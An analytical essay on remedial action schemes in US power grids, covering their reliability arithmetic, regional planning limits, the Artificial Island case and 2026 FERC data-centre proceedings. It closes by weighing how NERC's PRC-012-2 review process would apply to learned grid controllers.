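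Both versions depend on a customer willing to lose 500 MW without warning. The planning standard's 75 MW limit on disconnecting demand would often rule out such a scheme for a town, but a data centre that has agreed to interruptible service may fall outside the limit.

### Speed, cost and 21,000 MW

CAISO's planning standards say that schemes can be put in place "much more quickly and at a much lower cost" than new infrastructure. SPP's *Remedial Action Schemes Guide for Interconnection Customer’s RAS Proposal* (2021) warns that a late approval delays the generator's connection agreement. But even with months of review, then design and construction, a scheme takes much less time than the line at Artificial Island in New Jersey, which took seven years from the call for proposals to completion.

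The saving is harder to check because the presentation gives no price for the scheme or the line in its example. For a rough estimate, suppose the third line costs $280 million, about as much as the Artificial Island project, and customers pay 10% of that, or $28 million, each year. With the outage figures used above, the two-line customer would lose 500 MW for 20 hours a year, or 10,000 MWh. Ignoring the cost of the scheme itself and of any failure, the scheme would cost the customer less than the line unless each lost megawatt-hour cost more than $2,800.

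Levitt and colleagues also say that schemes enabled 21,000 MW of new renewables to connect in California, 16,000 MW of it counted as firm capacity, though their chart includes batteries as well as wind and solar. The source is a CAISO briefing whose title refers to resources "available" for near-term interconnection, so the total may include projects that had not yet connected. The total also doesn't show how much of this capacity could have connected without a scheme, perhaps later or with a lower limit on output. It is good evidence that California relies heavily on schemes, but not that they added 21,000 MW to the grid.

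### What happens to the margin

A spare line carries extra power as soon as another line trips, while a scheme has to detect the event and act correctly. If the scheme in the two-line example fails once in a hundred times, the customer loses its whole supply about once in 45 years, nearly always because the scheme failed. With three lines, the customer would lose its supply only if a second line tripped while the first was under repair. Such a trip would happen about once in 146 years, and operators might have time to reduce the load between the two trips.

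Operators in PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, do not reserve capacity in case a scheme fails. Because each scheme has built-in redundancy, PJM's operations manual (2026) treats a line loss followed by the failure of the line's scheme as a double contingency and tells operators to take no precautions against it. This assumes the two failures are unrelated, but one wrongly set relay caused both in the 2017 disturbance in the north-east.

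Schemes also add work in the control room. When PJM's computer predicts an overload that an approved scheme could relieve, staff may have to ask the owner to enable it, confirm that it works, change the contingency in PJM's model and log the new status. PJM does not receive live status from every scheme, so it relies on owners to report changes. A similar gap in what operators could see contributed to the Wyoming disturbance of November 2025.

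CAISO warns of these problems in its planning guide, in a passage that Levitt and Mohan (2026) quote in a footnote to *Supplemental Affidavit of Andrew Levitt and Aniruddh Mohan*. Heavier use of the grid increases exposure to a scheme that fails or acts wrongly, and the combined effect of many schemes on reliability is hard to assess. Features that are acceptable separately can together make a scheme too complex for the software that runs the electricity market. The June presentation mentions complexity but omits this passage.

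Southern California Edison has had the same difficulty. Zhang and Rodriguez write that current technology is reaching its limits in managing interactions among stand-alone schemes, as new generators require more complex schemes. The utility is responding with the centralised system described earlier, which can coordinate a cluster of projects and avoid excessive tripping.

The party that benefits from a scheme may not be the one that bears its risk. A generator may connect years early because a scheme can cut off other people's supply. According to Levitt and colleagues, CAISO addresses this by prohibiting a new generator's scheme from disconnecting firm load, but the generator may pay customers to accept interruption. Generators also bear a risk, because a scheme can trip them after a fault on someone else's line. The fairness of this depends on whether they agreed to it in exchange for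 an earlier connection.

### Regional limits

American grid operators disagree about how far a scheme may replace an upgrade. The next table applies each of their planning rules, as summarized by Levitt and colleagues, to the 500 MW cut in the two-line example.

| Region | Role of schemes | Main limit | Would the 500 MW cut fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (CAISO) | May replace an upgrade | 250 MW of load after a single contingency | No, if the limit applies to new large customers |
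| Texas (ERCOT) | Bridge to an upgrade | Problem expected to last under five years | Only temporarily |
| Central states (SPP) | May replace an upgrade if no other process requires one | 200 MW of load and 600 MW of generation | Only if a zone sets a higher load limit and SPP approves it |
| PJM | Used together with upgrades | No load shedding | No |
| Central states (MISO) | Operator may consider one as a substitute | Should be temporary | Perhaps, temporarily |
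| New York (NYISO) | For temporary conditions and severe outages | Not a substitute for a permanent upgrade | No |
| New England (ISO-NE) | For a few kinds of contingency | Two circuits on one tower, a small local area, or equipment already out | Perhaps, if local or during maintenance |

The presentation's main example would therefore face an obstacle in every region if it were used permanently for ordinary service. A utility could still use a smaller scheme, or the operators could change their rules. The example is a proposal for new policy rather than a practice most operators already allow.

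In California, schemes must also be "simple and manageable" as well as within the size limit. Developers have contested how strictly CAISO should apply such rules. When CAISO proposed tighter guidelines in 2022, CalWEA (2022), the state's wind energy association, supported simpler designs but warned that projects already waiting to connect could face more upgrades, higher costs and longer delays. After comments from the power company AES, CAISO's final proposal (2023) allowed one guideline to be relaxed where tripping a generator is highly effective and causes no complexity or implementation problems.

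Texas has the most developed rules for ending reliance on a scheme. Under ERCOT's operating guide (2025), a scheme proposed since June 2020 must be necessary to prevent a violation of security criteria that market tools cannot resolve. If ERCOT can solve the problem by paying some generators to produce more and others less, it does not approve the scheme. The owner must also submit an exit strategy that names the transmission project or other measure that will address the problem.

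ERCOT reviews each scheme at least every three years and checks whether the grid still needs it, which the five-yearly evaluation in PRC-012-2 does not explicitly require. If not, ERCOT can retire the scheme after inviting comments. If a scheme trips a generator more than twice in six months without a disturbance or contingency to explain it, ERCOT may also reduce the capacity the generator can make available until the owner shows that it can control the generator's output.

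A pending amendment would loosen the Texas rule slightly by allowing schemes that help certain generators deliver a required minimum of their output. So even an operator that wants few schemes finds some useful for more than emergencies.

PJM's manual has no fixed expiry date for schemes, but it gives four reasons to consider retiring one:

- the associated transmission project is complete
- the original reliability problem has gone
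- other changes have relieved the congestion
- the scheme has not armed for several years

PPL Electric (2020), a utility in the PJM region, likewise describes a scheme as a temporary measure for when an upgrade won't be ready in time.

SPP's megawatt limit and ERCOT's time limit address different risks, so it would make sense for a region to use both kinds. With only a megawatt limit, a 200 MW scheme can stay in place for decades while the grid changes around it, and with only a time limit, a large temporary scheme can do great damage in its first year.

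### Artificial Island

Artificial Island, on the Delaware River in New Jersey, has three nuclear units: Salem 1, Salem 2 and Hope Creek. Levitt and colleagues present it as a case where PJM paid for a large upgrade to retire a scheme, but the account in PJM's own papers is more complicated.

The plants can lose synchronism with the grid if a fault occurs while an important line is out. Since 1987, a special protection scheme has helped manage this risk, together with an operating guide that limits the plants' megawatt output and sets the minimum reactive power they must supply to support voltage. For example, with all three units running and the line from Hope Creek to Red Lion out, operators had to reduce total output from 3,818 MW to 2,900 MW at once.

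PJM (2017) counted 338 occasions between 2000 and 2016 when line outages brought the guide into use, about 20 a year. The count shows how much manual work accompanied the scheme, not how often the scheme operated. PJM had revised the guide eleven times since 1987, as owners added lines and raised the plants' output. New lines had also raised local voltage, so the reactive power that kept the generators stable could push voltage above its limit. Maintenance also suffered, with the owner completing only 13 of 30 planned outages of the Hope Creek–Red Lion line between 2010 and 2016.

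In 2013 PJM invited proposals for a remedy and received 26, with estimated costs from about $100 million to $1.55 billion. PJM's *Artificial Island Project Recommendation White Paper* (2015) recommended a package costing $275.45 million:

- a 230-kilovolt line under the Delaware River
- a device at a nearby substation to control voltage swings
- fibre-optic links for faster protection
- new transformer settings at the plants

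The published objectives were to allow full output during a line outage, improve stability and simplify operations. They did not include removing the scheme.

By February 2016 the estimate had risen to $420 million, and that August PJM's board suspended the project. It resumed in 2017 at an estimated $280 million, with the new line but without the voltage device or the fibre-optic links. PJM found that the voltage device was unnecessary if operators followed a stricter rule and kept voltage at the plants above about 527.5 kilovolts. In four and a half years of records, the lowest voltage during the outages studied was 528.1 kilovolts. PJM also relied on software that recalculated stability limits from live data about every five minutes.

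PJM acknowledged that it was "conceivable to continue to operate indefinitely" without the project, and that the periodic cuts in output and the maintenance difficulties were mainly economic problems. Its chief reliability concern was that several units might trip together and leave operators 30 minutes to bring flows elsewhere on the grid back within limits. Recent studies had found that the grid could survive losing all three units. PJM still preferred to build the project, because the extra path would make the grid more resilient and help the plants shut down safely during recovery from a blackout.

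The line entered service in 2020, and Levitt and colleagues report that the scheme's owner then modified the scheme. It therefore remained in some form of use, although the case is presented as a retirement. The case is good evidence that a scheme and its operating rules can become burdensome over 30 years, but it is not evidence that this scheme failed or that the line paid for itself.

Building the line also raised the question of whether some customers should pay for a benefit to others. PJM initially allocated $246 million, or 89% of the cost, to the Delmarva zone across the river, although the generators were in New Jersey. Utility Dive reported that later analyses would have moved most of the cost to New Jersey and Pennsylvania. RTO Insider's *Artificial Island Cost Dispute is Over* put the project at $266.5 million when FERC ended its part in the dispute.

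### Data centres before FERC in 2026

The argument over relying on schemes became more urgent as data centres sought to connect beside power stations. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create new transmission services for such sites. In February 2026 PJM proposed services that included two "non-firm" ones, under which it could interrupt a site's supply from the grid. PJM would require protection systems at these sites, which might include remedial action schemes, and planned to start the services by 2029.

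PJM wanted to offer one of these services only while a site's own generator was out, partly to limit the number of permanent protection systems, which it feared might operate incorrectly and set off cascading outages. Its independent market monitor said the system could become "unmanageable" if many data centres used the service.

Levitt and Mohan, testifying for Eolian, replied that PJM was confusing two kinds of equipment. A data centre might use 800 MW, have two 350 MW generators on site and be allowed to draw 100 MW from the grid. If one generator failed, the site would draw 450 MW, so a relay would disconnect 350 MW of its load. The relay measures and controls only equipment at the site, and the grid supplies 100 MW before and after. An ordinary remedial action scheme might cut the data centre's load because a line many miles away had tripped.

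The distinction is sound because the site's relay enforces a fixed limit, so it needs no table of distant contingencies that becomes outdated as the grid changes. Levitt and Mohan add that the relay is needed less when the site has booked enough grid capacity for its full load, so restricting bookings would increase reliance on it. But one wrong setting, copied to many sites, could still make them disconnect load simultaneously.

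They also concede that complexity will probably limit how many sites can have ordinary schemes. Beyond that limit, PJM could reduce a non-firm customer's load before any line trips. The customer would be interrupted more often, but PJM could connect it without another scheme. SPP and ERCOT have proposed similar services. Under SPP's proposal, customers must move to firm service within seven years.

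In June 2026 FERC told regional grid operators to fix their rules for data centres. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules on Data Centers* that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that FERC's David LaCerte warned the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

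PJM then proposed IRAS, a new emergency step that would begin in June 2027. Power Magazine explains that PJM's operators would use it when reserves ran short, before asking existing customers to reduce demand. Despite its name, IRAS is not a remedial action scheme. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, which would have curtailed large loads that lacked matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory.

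The operators filed further reforms in November. PJM proposed to study large loads and generators together in a single one-year review, and other filings covered flexible loads, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A faster study would weaken one argument for schemes, which is that the ordinary process takes so long, but it would not speed up the construction of a line.

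### What a cap on reliance should measure

A limit on the size of each scheme doesn't limit how much several schemes could disconnect at once, as the earlier example of four schemes with the same controller showed. Schemes that protect lines in the same corridor raise the same problem, because one storm could trigger them all. A regulator should therefore add up everything that a single event or shared fault could make the schemes disconnect, and could compare the total with the largest loss the grid can survive.

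The time a scheme spends armed matters as much as its size. A simple measure of the risk that it fails to act is

expected loss per year = share of the year armed × triggering events per year × chance of failure × megawatts lost if it fails.

In the two-line example the scheme is always armed. With two line trips a year and a 1% chance of failure, it fails about once in 50 years. In the maintenance example the scheme is armed for three weeks a year, so under the same assumptions it fails about once in 870 years. Each failure would cut off the same 1,000 MW customer, so a limit based only on megawatts would apply equally to both schemes. Levitt and colleagues' case is much stronger for the maintenance scheme.

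An average can hide a rare disaster, so this measure should supplement the limit on total megawatts. A separate limit should reflect how many armed schemes operators can follow at once. A grid operator could find that number in a training simulator by gradually adding schemes and recording how long staff take to notice that one has the wrong status.

Some of the necessary data already exist. In Texas, owners must report each month when every scheme armed and reset, and ERCOT passes the reports to the body that monitors reliability. PJM logs the changes it directs. The main missing data are failure rates. A regulator could start with a cautious failure rate, such as 1%, and accept a lower one from owners whose operating and test records support it. Non-firm customers beyond the cap could still connect if they agreed to reduce their load before a line failed.

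## What carries over to learned grid controllers

The schemes described so far follow rules that engineers can write out and read. A learned controller instead uses numbers called weights to turn measurements into actions. A training program adjusts the weights until the controller responds well to recorded data or to a simulated grid. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions in the simulator, scores the results and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers can't read the reasons for an action from the weights.

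Learned controllers are attractive because planners can't study every state of a grid. Idaho Power's scheme, for example, has space for only 1,000 combinations of existing outages. A trained model outputs an action for any combination, including ones nobody thought of, but the action isn't guaranteed to be good.

### The argument in premises

The case for giving a learned controller the authority of a remedial action scheme runs as follows:

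1. Grids already let automatic schemes disconnect power stations and customers in a fraction of a second, with no person approving the action.
2. They do so on the strength of a known procedure of studies, independent review, tests, analysis of operations and periodic re-evaluation.
3. A learned controller can go through the same procedure.
4. A learned controller can therefore earn the same authority.

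This argument is an inference from PRC-012-2, which does not discuss learned controllers. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2025) gives utilities ten recommendations for deploying AI, none of which uses the standard as a model.

The first premise is true, but remedial action schemes are allowed to act without an operator because no operator could act in time. The case for giving a learned controller the same authority is weaker if it performs no better than a fixed table.

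The second premise is partly true. The procedure determines whether an owner may switch a scheme on, but the disturbance of November 2025 showed that it doesn't prove the scheme is safe. Engineers also trust these schemes because they can check the logic.

Most of the disagreement will likely be over the third premise. The steps in the procedure that examine what a scheme can do to the grid work for any kind of controller, but those that examine how it decides were written for rules that a reviewer can read.

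### Requirement by requirement

| Requirement | What carries over | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The owner submits a dossier | Add the training data, the simulator and a fixed copy of the weights |
| R2, R3 | An independent reviewer must approve | Add expertise in machine learning |
| R4 | Planners re-evaluate against the current grid | Rerun the controller on the new grid model, and sooner if conditions leave the range it was trained on |
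| R5 | Owners analyse every operation | Compare the action with the alternatives, as well as with the design |
| R6, R7 | Owners plan and carry out corrections | Check that retraining has not spoiled other responses |
| R8 | Technicians test inputs, channels, outputs and timing | Add many more decision cases, with answers from a separate study |
| R9 | The coordinator keeps a database | Record the model version and the source of its training |

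Independent review carries over well to learned controllers because many of the problems a Reliability Coordinator can spot, such as a conflict with a neighbour's scheme, don't depend on the controller's internal logic. The review's weak point is an inaccurate grid model, which is a more serious problem for a controller trained in simulation because the model shapes every response.

PRC-012-2 also makes the scheme's owner responsible for submitting, testing and correcting it, and buying the model from a vendor would not change that. The standard doesn't assign liability for damage, however. Stewart and colleagues warn that if an AI device causes a grid event, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator is liable.

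Classifying schemes by consequence also carries over to learned controllers, and Stewart and colleagues reach the same idea independently. They would let an AI system write outage messages to customers by itself, but want human supervision for one that controls a transmission breaker. The limited impact category follows the same reasoning.

Analysis of every operation needs more adaptation. R5 requires checking whether the scheme responded as designed. For a learned controller, an engineer can replay the recorded inputs through a saved copy of the model and check that it produces the same action. This would reveal a hardware fault, but a bad decision would pass the check because the model still followed its weights. The questions about effectiveness and adverse effects therefore matter most. To answer them, an analyst would have to simulate other actions from the same starting point and see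 whether any would have worked better.

A learned controller could also act too often for its owner to analyse each operation. If a scheme trips a generator twice a year, its owner has two events a year to analyse. But a controller that adjusts generators every second takes 600 actions in a ten-minute disturbance, so its owner would have to analyse the disturbance as a whole.

### A controller limited to 300 MW

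The worst a controller can do by acting wrongly depends on which breakers it can open. The two-line plant from the beginning produces 1,000 MW, and each of its lines can carry 700 MW. Suppose it has ten 100 MW units, and the owner wires a learned controller to the breakers of three of them. The controller then cannot trip more than 300 MW, whatever its weights are.

Three breakers allow seven different trips: any one unit, any pair, or all three. Planners can simulate all seven with both lines in service. If the grid stays stable and within its limits in all seven cases, no single wrong trip can push it outside them in the conditions studied. This result doesn't depend on how the controller decides what to trip, so planners can establish it without examining the model.

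Reviewers of a learned controller should require that the grid can withstand any action the controller can take, whatever the cause. PRC-012-2 does not require quite this analysis, because its test for unwanted operation leaves out bad decisions by healthy equipment. Reviewers may find such mistakes in a fixed scheme by reading its logic, but in a learned controller they are the main danger.

The limit has to be physical, because a single software fault could remove a limit coded into the same computer as the model. The controller should also be unable to reconnect a unit, because repeatedly switching 300 MW off and on could disturb the grid more than losing it once.

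A limit in megawatts is not enough if the controller can choose among many targets, because the more breakers it can operate, the harder it is to test every possible action. Suppose it may shed up to 300 MW of customer demand in blocks of 30 MW. If the owner wires it to only ten blocks, there are 1,023 possible actions, and a computer that runs one simulation a minute can test them all in about 17 hours. If it can pick any ten or fewer from twenty blocks, still within the 300 MW limit, there are 616,665 possible actions, and the same computer would need about 14 months.

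A learned controller is most likely to make a mistake in a situation unlike its training, such as a severe disturbance, when a mistake can also do more harm. The S Line scheme's trip of 432 MW in 2011 did its damage because the grid was already failing. Planners should therefore repeat the seven simulations for the grid as it would be after each credible contingency. With 200 contingencies, that makes 1,400 cases, which is still manageable.

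If ten plants used the same model, each with a 300 MW limit, one error in the model could trip 3,000 MW. That is more than the output of the two Palo Verde reactors whose loss the western grid could withstand. The limit needs to apply to the total that all controllers sharing a model can trip.

The 300 MW limit caps the loss from a wrong action, but a missed action at full output could mean losing the plant's whole 1,000 MW. Worst-case analysis can therefore establish security but not dependability, which has to come from tests of the controller's decisions or from a backup that doesn't depend on the controller.

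### Conditions that nobody listed in advance

NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme covers schemes that detect "predetermined" conditions. A controller that activates when a specified line opens, then lets a model choose the response, probably fits. One that monitors fifty measurements and acts on patterns nobody specified in advance arguably does not. It might then fall outside PRC-012-2, and its owner would not need approval under the standard. The standard may therefore apply less to controllers that depart further from fixed logic, even though their risk calls for more oversight. NERC could close this gap by defining schemes by their effect on the grid.

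The dossier has a similar weakness. The owner must supply the detection logic and the "settings/parameters that control the operation" of the scheme. A file with a million weights might meet that requirement as worded, even though a reviewer could learn almost nothing from it.

The standard already accepts some unpredictability. NERC asks owners to discuss the performance of communication systems with non-deterministic timing, such as Ethernet, but does not forbid them. Engineers measure the delay and allow for it. Supporters of learned control can cite this as a precedent, but a learned controller's wrong decisions can take many forms, whereas delay is a single quantity with a range that engineers understand.

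They can also point to existing schemes such as Idaho Power's, whose tables have room for more than 57 million coefficients, and no reviewer checks each one. Planners also derive those coefficients from simulations, so fixed and learned controllers are more alike than they sound. The important difference is that each coefficient belongs to a known contingency, outage and season, so an engineer can correct a wrong one without changing the rest, whereas most weights in a neural network affect many responses at once.

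Testers can also see from readable rules where a scheme's behaviour changes, but a learned controller may change its response at points that nobody knows about. If the controller takes 20 measurements as input and a tester tries ten values of each, there are 10^20 combinations, which would take about three million years to test at a million per second. Many of these combinations could never occur on a real grid, but the tester has no table showing which of the others matter.

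### Copies and new versions

Voting among identical copies of a model does not protect against an error in that model. Stewart and colleagues recommend using several models with different designs, but those could still share an error if they trained on the same simulator. For example, three differently designed networks trained on the western grid models of early 1996 would all have learned to control a simulated grid without the power swings that broke the real one apart that August.

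Smaller simulation errors matter too. Stewart and colleagues put the combined inaccuracy of simulated training data at around 10%. For a line that can carry 700 MW, that is an error of 70 MW, so a controller could learn to leave 770 MW on it. A fixed scheme designed with the same simulator would have the same error in its threshold, but an engineer could see the threshold and add a margin. Stewart and colleagues also say that simulated data often omits unusual cases that occur on real grids.

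Every retrained version of a controller is best treated as having new logic, which makes it a functional modification that needs approval. An owner could argue that retraining alters only numbers and is therefore a change of settings, which needs no approval. But moving a threshold from 500 to 450 MW affects the scheme's behaviour only between those two values, whereas new weights can change it for any input.

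That would limit how often owners could retrain. Stewart and colleagues suggest retraining or revalidating a model perhaps every year, or after major system changes. A yearly update would spend up to four months in review, which is workable. If an owner retrained every month, four versions could be under review at once, and each might be out of date before the coordinator approved it.

Reviewers could save time by concentrating on how the new version of a controller differs from the old one. The owner would run both on the same set of, say, 10,000 cases and list every case in which they choose different actions. If there were 200 such cases, planners could study each one. This would show where behaviour had changed within the test set, but not outside it.

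### How much a clean test record proves

If reviewers cannot read a controller's logic, they have to rely more on counting its successes and failures. A controller that fails in a fraction p of situations has a probability of (1 − p)^n of passing n independent trials in a row. With p at 1% and n at 300, that is about 0.049. A controller that fails more than 1% of the time would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials, which is why the earlier estimate called for about 300 operations to show a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

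The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the strictness of the target. The table assumes one real disturbance a month, or one simulation a minute.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time with real disturbances | Time in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 years | 29 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 years | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 years | 50 hours |
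| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 years | 21 days |

Simulation makes it easy to count failures over many trials, but the result covers only conditions like those sampled. Suppose the test cases represent 98% of the hours in a year, and the other 2% have unusual combinations of outages and flows that nobody simulated. The controller could pass all 300 trials and still fail in every emergency during those hours. If emergencies were ten times as likely then, as they might be on a stressed grid, those hours would account for about 17% of emergencies. The controller could therefore fail in about one emergency in six, even though its test record seemed to indicate a 1% failure rate.

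The trials must also be independent. Three hundred simulations of one fault, with demand varied slightly each time, count as far fewer than 300 independent trials. If engineers retrain the controller after each failure and retest it on the same cases, an eventual clean record mainly shows that the controller has learned those cases.

Running the controller on live measurements before giving it any authority can help detect unwanted trips. In this arrangement, which Stewart and colleagues call shadow mode, the controller only records what it would have done. Engineers ran the upgraded controllers at Jim Bridger in a similar monitoring mode. If the controller records no unwanted trips in a year, its true rate could still be as high as three a year at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one every ten years would take about 30 years without an unwanted trip. Running it at 30 sites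 for one year would be quicker, but sites on the same grid share weather and disturbances, so their records don't amount to 30 independent years.

An accuracy figure needs a clear unit, because the number of mistakes depends on how often the system makes decisions. Stewart and colleagues' example of a criterion for moving to automatic control is that the system's recommendations are correct 99% of the time in a pilot. If the system makes ten recommendations a day, that means about one mistake every ten days. If it decides once a second whether to trip a generator, it means 864 mistakes a day, and a fixed scheme with that record would never pass a review.

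Formal verification could avoid some of these limits because it proves a property for every input in a defined range. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review that also covers grid research, reports proposals to use verification to certify a learned model's output or to find the inputs for which a conventional solver should take over. It also describes verification algorithms that bound the error of a learned model of power-system dynamics against the equations it approximates. Such a proof would be much stronger than 300 trials, but engineers would still have to check that the equations match the grid.

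### Published tests of learned control

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent test of emergency control in *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*. Their controllers are meant to keep generators in step after a fault. Each generator has its own controller, which also receives the frequency deviations of the two generators most strongly linked to its own in the post-fault network. They trained the controllers on five faults in a simulated 39-node test grid and tested them on those five and three new ones.

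The grid became stable in all 24 trials. Compared with a centralised controller, the method cut the mean time to stability by 72.4% and used 7 to 14 times less control power. The experiment was meant to compare methods, and these are good results for that purpose, but they are weak evidence for arming a controller. Twenty-four trials without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 12%. If the trials were spread evenly over the eight faults, only nine involved new faults, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% on new faults. If repeated trials of the same fault also tend to end the same way, those nine trials amount to only three independent ones, and the limit rises to 63%.

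A reviewer would also want to know how each controller determines which neighbours to take data from. The choice depends on the network after the fault, so either information about that network has to reach the controller within the time available, or engineers have to work out the neighbours for each fault beforehand, which would bring back a list of predetermined conditions.

Speed is a further difficulty. *Quantum-Embedded Dynamic Security Control using Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning reacts to instability only as it develops over several control steps. Once the generators' rotor angles have separated, even very large corrective actions may fail. In the paper's example, a model predicts that instability will occur 150 milliseconds after relays clear the fault. A learned controller that has to watch the disturbance first would have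 trouble replacing the scheme at Jim Bridger, which has only 83 milliseconds to act from the start of the most severe fault.

Other learned controllers have more time to act. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) trains a controller to keep lines within their limits before and after the loss of any one element, and to improve the damping of the grid's most critical oscillation. The study compares it with a controller trained only on line limits and with a policy that does nothing until a limit is violated, using random load patterns not seen in training. This is preventive control, which moves the grid to a safer state before anything fails, so there may be time to check each proposed action with a conventional power-flow study. The 83 milliseconds after a fault are too short for that check.

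A learned model can also do just part of a scheme's work. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report from the IEEE's relaying committee (PES PSRC), lists two detection tasks among its emerging applications: finding faults that draw little current and spotting slow voltage instability early. If a learned detector feeds a fixed table of actions, the reviewer can still read the table and must rely on test statistics only for the detector.

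### What policy papers recommend

Stewart and colleagues rate the possible consequences of AI failures and attacks for different uses on the grid, and they put autonomous real-time control in the highest category. In one of their examples, false frequency data causes the controller to separate parts of the grid. Something similar happened in South Australia in 2018, but with fixed logic and accurate data. They rate the drawbacks of not using AI for autonomous control as only moderate, so by their ratings this is one of the less urgent uses to adopt. They expect those drawbacks to grow as grids become too complex for people to manage unaided.

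They say that no standard method exists for testing whether AI is safe to deploy on the grid in all scenarios, and that there is no widespread regulation of its use in the electricity sector. They advise deploying it in stages. A system first runs in shadow mode, then makes recommendations that people approve, and then controls specific functions once it has met clear criteria. They also want rule-based checks on its outputs, a manual override and a conventional backup. They give remedial action schemes as an example of a use in which a late answer is worthless.

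This advice overlaps with PRC-012-2 on classification and testing but omits the standard's most distinctive feature, approval by a coordinator outside the owner's company. The paper instead suggests that each utility set up an internal committee to review the AI system's decisions. An internal committee knows the equipment better, but it shares the owner's interest in getting the project into service.

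NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. Stewart and colleagues recommend it to utilities as a guide to common pitfalls and successful strategies. They also cite a NERC report's warning that people often wrongly assume an AI system reasons as they do. NERC's standards plan for 2027 to 2029 includes work on AI tools, so a specific rule may follow.

Grid operators describe modest uses so far. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning in real-time operation as decision support that gives operators insights and recommendations. CAISO has been piloting an assistant that helps staff work through outage reports. Stewart and colleagues' boldest example is a system at the utility Entergy Louisiana that uses smart-meter data. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes, partly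 by rerouting power automatically. The system works on local distribution networks, where a wrong action would normally affect far fewer customers than a wrong action by a transmission scheme could.

### Ways to restrict a learned controller

An owner could use the model only as a design tool. Planners would record the action it selects in thousands of simulated cases and then fit a fixed table to the results. If the table matched the model in 9,700 cases out of 10,000, planners would study the other 300 and decide each one themselves. The result would be an ordinary scheme, and PRC-012-2 would apply to it unchanged. The owner would lose whatever the model did better in cases too complicated for a table, which may be the reason for using a model. This is probably the best option for schemes that must act within a few cycles, because their responses have to be ready in advance anyway.

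Another option is to let the model act but have conventional logic check each action. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), the learned part makes high-level decisions and a separate safety shield enforces limits as the system runs. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a method that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one it calculates to be safe. The largest remaining voltage violation was about 1% of nominal voltage, which was acceptable in operation, but the method could not guarantee safety without a further fallback. A shield that calculates safety with the same grid model as the controller will share that model's errors, but a fixed limit on which breakers the controller can open will not.

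A limiter only blocks wrong actions, so the owner also needs a conventional scheme that acts if the model doesn't. At Jim Bridger, the existing scheme needs 61 of the 83 milliseconds available, so as a backup it could wait at most 22 milliseconds for the model to act. Alternatively, a fixed table could set how much generation to trip while the model selects the units. When the five-unit plant has to trip two units at full output, any of the ten possible pairs removes 600 MW. The model could select the pair that is cheapest to restart, and a poor choice would cost money without overloading the line.

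The model can be limited to giving advice, with no authority to act. This suits work that takes minutes, such as planning an outage or deciding when to arm a scheme, since dispatchers already arm some schemes on a computer's recommendation. The advice can still do harm if people follow it without checking, as PacifiCorp's operators followed a conventional simulation before the Wyoming disturbance of 2025. A cautious rule would let the model recommend arming a scheme earlier than the approved table requires, but never later.

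Freezing the weights between approvals prevents unreviewed changes. If the software has no random element, the same inputs then produce the same action, so engineers can repeat tests and replay real events. Like a fixed table, a frozen model becomes outdated as the grid changes, but the owner may find this harder to notice. Stewart and colleagues suggest flagging data outside the range of the training data. An owner could go further and hand control to a fixed scheme whenever that flag appears. The flag would catch a flow higher than any in the training data, but it could miss a new combination of ordinary values.

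These restrictions are easiest to combine where the grid can tolerate a short delay. Suppose the two-line plant loses one line, and the other can carry the resulting overload for ten minutes. A frozen learned controller could have the first two minutes to reduce the output of the three units it controls. If the line were still above its rating after that, a conventional scheme would trip the units. The wiring would limit a wrong action to 300 MW, and the conventional scheme would cover a failure to act. The owner might get a smoother response with fewer full trips, and each real event would add to the controller's record without the grid having depended on the controller.
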